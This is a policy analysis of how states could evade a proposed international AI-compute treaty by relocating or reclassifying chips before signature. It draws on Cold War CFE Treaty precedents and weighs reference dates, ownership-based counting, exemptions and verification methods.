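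In an appendix, Scher and colleagues do recommend that, before the agreement takes effect, governments track their larger clusters, gather intelligence on one another's clusters and voluntarily disclose major facilities. These steps would help others notice that chips had been moved away, but would not oblige the owner to bring them back or give them up. The appendix also allows up to two years to find the smallest covered clusters, although the draft agreement requires a full register after 120 days.

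The draft forbids parties to "otherwise reassign chips to evade this requirement". Because this rule depends on motive, a government could say that it had moved the chips for some other reason. The rule is weaker in this respect than the Soviet promise of June 1991, under which equipment counted "irrespective of assignment".

The limit on training also has a gap. Models that exist when the agreement enters into force may stay in use, and further training on them may not exceed 10²³ operations, so a company that expected the agreement could train a very large model just before it began. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would reach the level the agreement would prohibit in less than three hours. An earlier cut-off date could in principle cover such models, but no government can recall every copy of a model after its developer has published it. Scher and colleagues accept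 this for the 50 to 100 models that were already above the limit in mid-2025.

### A state with three million chips

A ceiling on national holdings makes the effect of early moves easier to calculate. Suppose a state and its companies hold chips worth 3.0 million H100-equivalents, and a proposed treaty would let them keep 1.0 million. Before signature, the state sends 1.2 million to a country outside the treaty and assigns 0.3 million to an agency that it calls exempt. It declares

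3.0 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 1.5 million,

and so has to give up 0.5 million.

| What the treaty counts | Counted holdings | Must give up | Left afterwards, including chips abroad and in the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | 1.5 million | 0.5 million | 2.5 million |
| The same, plus the agency's chips | 1.8 million | 0.8 million | 2.2 million |
| What the state held before the moves | 3.0 million | 2.0 million | 1.0 million |

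The two moves reduce the state's obligation by three quarters, about the same proportion as the Soviet transfers did for ground weapons. A rule that ignores assignment recovers 0.3 million of the missing 1.5 million. Recovering the other 1.2 million depends on the reference date or on whether the treaty covers chips in other countries.

The MIRI draft would not require the state to give up any chips, but the early moves would still matter. The agency's 0.3 million would have to be in the register. The 1.2 million abroad would not, and together they could reach the 10²⁴ limit in

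10,000 seconds ÷ 12 ≈ 830 seconds,

or 14 minutes. This takes the time that Scher and colleagues give for 100,000 H100s and assumes that 12 times as many could work together equally well. In practice they would probably be slower, but not by enough to make the limit safe.

### Counting from an earlier date

If the reference date comes before the moves, the state gains nothing by making them. The opening of the talks would have been a good date for tanks, because Soviet holdings in Europe were falling. But chip holdings usually rise. If the state in the example had doubled its stock over the past year, it held only 1.5 million chips a year ago. Setting the reference date at that point would require it to give up 0.5 million, no more than its own declaration does.

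The treaty could instead use the highest count on any of several dates:

reduction liability = (highest of the counts at the opening of talks, at signature and at entry into force) − permitted maximum

This adds one date to the CFE formula. It still misses chips that a state buys after the talks open and sends away before signature, unless the parties also count at regular intervals in between.

The first date for counting holdings should be earlier than the proposal itself. If negotiators announce that they will count next month's holdings, owners have a month to act, as buyers of Samsung's memory did in December 2024.

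An early date can also penalize a state that was not trying to evade the cap. Suppose the 1.2 million chips had gone to foreign buyers in ordinary sales. The state would have to give up 2.0 million chips but would have only 1.8 million left. A workable treaty would have to subtract genuine sales from the required reduction. Subtracting all 1.2 million would lower it to 0.8 million, so the parties would argue over whether the sales were genuine.

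The state claiming the credit should have to prove that neither it nor its companies can use the chips, take them back or direct their resale. This would be hard on some honest sellers, who may not know what their customers do. The alternative is to count every chip that left, as the United States did with the tanks it sent to the Gulf, but a state would be unlikely to accept this for more than a small number of chips.

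### Whether anyone could reconstruct past holdings

An early date is useful only if the parties can establish what each held on that date. This is easier for chips than it was for Soviet tanks, because most chips passed through a few private companies that kept accounts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. They expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace.

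Public data already go some way. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole. The others belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. If the same share were untraceable in the example, the uncertainty would be

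3.0 × (4.5 ÷ 20.2) ≈ 0.67 million.

That uncertainty is small enough to show that about 1.2 million chips had gone, but too large to settle a dispute over 300,000. Investigators with legal powers should do better than Epoch AI, which had to rely on published information. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The difference between those figures, 900,000, is almost as large as the cap in the example.

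Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Epoch AI identified the facilities housing the chips in only 15 per cent of cases, although it looked only for large sites. A treaty that counts chips by territory, as the CFE counted weapons, would need their locations. Sales records and company accounts are better suited to a treaty that counts by owner.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. In the study behind that figure, a program that classified satellite pictures recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. One such study cannot show what intelligence agencies can find. Archived pictures could also establish when a company built a data centre, but not how many chips it held on a given day. American analysts had the same trouble counting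 tanks in covered storage.

Electricity records come closer to a count. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 chips, the 1.2 million chips that left would have drawn about 1,200 megawatts, and a fall of that size should be visible in old utility data. But a foreign government would need the state's cooperation to see those data. Other industries also use power in a similar way. American officials, for example, have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The records also measure only use, so chips that were not running would not show up in them.

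A chip registry would be more precise than any of these, but only from the day it opened. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. Some of the technology for one is already being developed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to verify where its chips are. If governments started registries now, a treaty several years away could use them for its starting count. If they wait for the treaty, the registries will have no record of where chips were before it.

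For the years before a registry exists, negotiators might do better to agree on how much compute each state must give up than to argue over evidence. The Washington Naval Treaty named the ships each country had to scrap, so reclassifying or moving them later made no difference. A compute treaty could similarly set an amount for each state and list the largest clusters by serial number. But warships were few and well known, and a state would probably not agree to an amount unless it thought the others had fair evidence for it.

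### Counting by owner and user

A treaty could also count all the chips that a state or its companies own or use, wherever the chips are. In the example, the 1.2 million chips abroad would still count as long as the state's companies owned them. The state would have to get down to 1.0 million in total, and moving chips abroad would not help it do so, whenever it moved them.

The harder case is a sale followed by a rental. Suppose that a foreign company buys the 1.2 million chips and rents half of them back to the first state's companies. A treaty that counts users as well as owners would give

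1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4 million,

and the state would have to give up 1.4 million. It could meet part of this by ending the rental contracts, but it could sign new ones later, so the parties would have to keep checking. Rented use also changes from hour to hour, and the treaty would need to specify an average or a peak. If the owner and the user were in different member countries, the drafters would have to decide which of them the chip counted against, or it would count twice.

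The MIRI draft already applies to users wherever their chips are in one respect, because each party must stop anyone within its jurisdiction from exceeding the training limits. This presumably includes a company that trains on rented chips abroad. But inspectors would have no right to enter a data centre in a country that had not joined. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly points out that American export controls assume someone can check how buyers use chips after sale, notice diversion through third countries and prevent access through the cloud, but provide no means of doing any of these.

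A cloud company in a member country could report its customers and their ultimate owners, much as the American rule of November 2026 requires. A company outside the treaty would have little reason to do so. The members have strong control over supply and could refuse to sell it more chips. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can detect and deter violations elsewhere. This argument is most convincing for chips not yet made. The 1.2 million chips in the example are already abroad, and the coalition can only wait for them to wear out or put pressure on the country that has them.

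The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies first on sanctions and similar measures. As a last resort, it permits sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities anywhere if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The CFE Treaty gave its signatories no comparable right to attack tank depots in Kazakhstan. A clause permitting strikes might deter countries from hosting such facilities, but it might also keep cautious governments from signing.

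A smaller step would be to hold each member responsible for its exports. Each member would list the chips that it or its companies had sent to non-members since the reference date, and those chips would count toward its cap until it showed that it had given up control of them. This would probably catch most large transfers by members, but not chips that a non-member had bought for itself, which would need a separate rule on supply.

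### Armed forces and other exemptions

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI chips and will not want foreigners to inspect them. The MIRI draft counts these chips but allows lighter checks on them. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. The 1991 settlement over Soviet naval and coastal forces was a similar compromise.

This is better than leaving such agencies out of the count, but it still rewards a state for moving chips to them. A data centre would become harder to inspect if an intelligence agency took it over, just as the three Soviet divisions did when they joined the navy. To prevent this, a treaty could keep any site that was civilian on the reference date open to ordinary inspection, whoever ran it later. Governments would dislike this rule, because they sometimes have good reasons to take over a civilian site.

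If negotiators could not avoid a full exemption, they could limit its size. With an allowance of 50,000 H100-equivalents for secret military work, only that part of the agency's 0.3 million would escape, and the state would have to give up

1.8 − 0.05 − 1.0 = 0.75 million.

Czechoslovakia's long export list showed what can happen when exemptions have no limit. The MIRI draft lets the technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities from the training limits. It sets no maximum for these exemptions, although the United States and China could each veto them.

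A limit on size does not help if nobody can check what is inside the exempt site. Baker and colleagues describe devices that could confirm an operator's declarations by measuring a cluster's power use or network traffic, without revealing the cluster's data. They warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack. For the next few years, a military exemption would probably depend mostly on intelligence and trust.

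The MIRI draft's challenge inspections are also weaker than they first appear, because the United States or China could block one on its own soil. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council approves the visit by consensus, and those two countries are the council's first members. Under the CFE Treaty, a host could also refuse an inspection, but it had to give assurances if it did.

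The draft is stronger on chips that a state says it has retired. It counts broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. Under such a rule, the Soviet army would have had to count weapons it had "written off" but not yet cut up.

It also leaves less room to evade the cap by redesigning chips, because it adds up the computing power of all the chips in a cluster, and a weaker chip still counts in proportion to its performance. A cluster is also covered if its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Nvidia's H20 has 96 gigabytes, so 14 of them would pass the limit, even though their combined training power is roughly that of one or two H100s. The thresholds in the American export rules, which tested each chip separately, did not cover the H20.

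### A standstill during the talks

States could agree at the start of negotiations that any chips they held would stay in their count, even if the chips later moved. Unlike the freeze that NATO considered in 1989, this standstill on the count would let companies keep selling chips and opening data centres abroad. They would have to report large transfers, and the treaty would later specify which transfers would reduce a state's count.

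The obvious weakness is that the other side must accept it, and a state that plans to move its chips has a strong reason to refuse. Agreement should be easiest at the beginning, before anyone knows what the ceilings will be or has moved much. The United States proposed using September holdings in late 1990, which was too late.

Scher and colleagues suggest stages that could lead to something similar. The United States and China would first track chips at home and exchange limited declarations. Later they would confidentially tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, including the location and size of the data centres, and would give notice of major training runs. Scher and colleagues present these steps as ways to build confidence, not as a starting count. But if the two governments agreed from the outset that the declarations could serve as evidence, they would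 have a record from before the final bargaining. Some officials might then declare less, so the exchange would work best if sales records could confirm the declarations.

A government that cannot get an agreement can still make a unilateral promise, as the United States did over its tanks in the Gulf. It could announce that it will count all its present chips in any future treaty and invite others to do the same. The promise would be politically binding at most, and a government that made it alone would accept a larger reduction than a rival that kept silent. But it would have stronger grounds to complain when the rival began moving its chips.

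### Holding back until the figures are settled

Western governments refused to ratify the CFE Treaty until the Soviet Union dealt with the weapons it had reassigned. Withholding ratification could also work for chips, but the MIRI draft makes this difficult because parties hand over their registers only after the agreement has entered into force. Exchanging registers at signature would be safer, because it would give each party time to question the others' registers before anyone is bound.

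The members could also release benefits in steps. Under the MIRI draft, they can buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while outsiders normally get none. Members could delay chip sales to a state with a disputed register until it explained the discrepancy. The delay would be a serious loss for a country that depends on imports, but would matter less to one that makes its own chips, as China is trying to do.

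All of this assumes that the other side wants the agreement, as the Soviet Union did. A government that cares little about a treaty will not open its records to save it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* warned in 2023 that governments would probably tolerate a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority for them.

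Delay would also do more harm than it did in 1991, when the Soviet army was shrinking while Western governments waited. During a dispute over a chip register, companies could go on buying chips and training models, and the state with the doubtful figures might be happy to let them. It would help to set a deadline after which the parties would use the higher of the two disputed figures until someone proved the lower one. The state with the better records would then have a reason to produce them.

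### How long an escaped stockpile stays useful

Chips lose their value much faster than tanks. Scher and colleagues write that an AI chip's life cycle is typically "only a few years", whereas Russia was still scrapping tanks in 2003 under a promise it made in 1991. If the host country could not replace the chips, a state that sent 1.2 million of them abroad would therefore gain a temporary advantage rather than a reserve that lasted decades.

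For the same reason, a compute treaty could not allow 40 months for reductions, as the CFE did. Much of a chip's working life would pass in that time, so a state could meet its obligation largely by giving up chips it was about to throw away. Counting in H100-equivalents helps a little, because a newer chip counts for more than an old one, whereas the CFE counted old and new tanks equally. Nvidia's older A100 has about a third of the H100's computing performance, so a state would have to give up about three A100s to keep one H100.

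There are two reasons not to rely on ageing alone. If a treaty restricts new chips, old ones will keep more of their value, because nobody can buy much better ones. And better training methods can make old chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year. If half of the 1.2 million chips still worked after three years, they could then do what

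0.6 million × 3³ ≈ 16 million

would be needed for today. The MIRI draft would ban the research behind such progress, but that ban would be harder to verify than a count of chips. If it failed, the chips that left before signature could become more dangerous for several years before they wore out.
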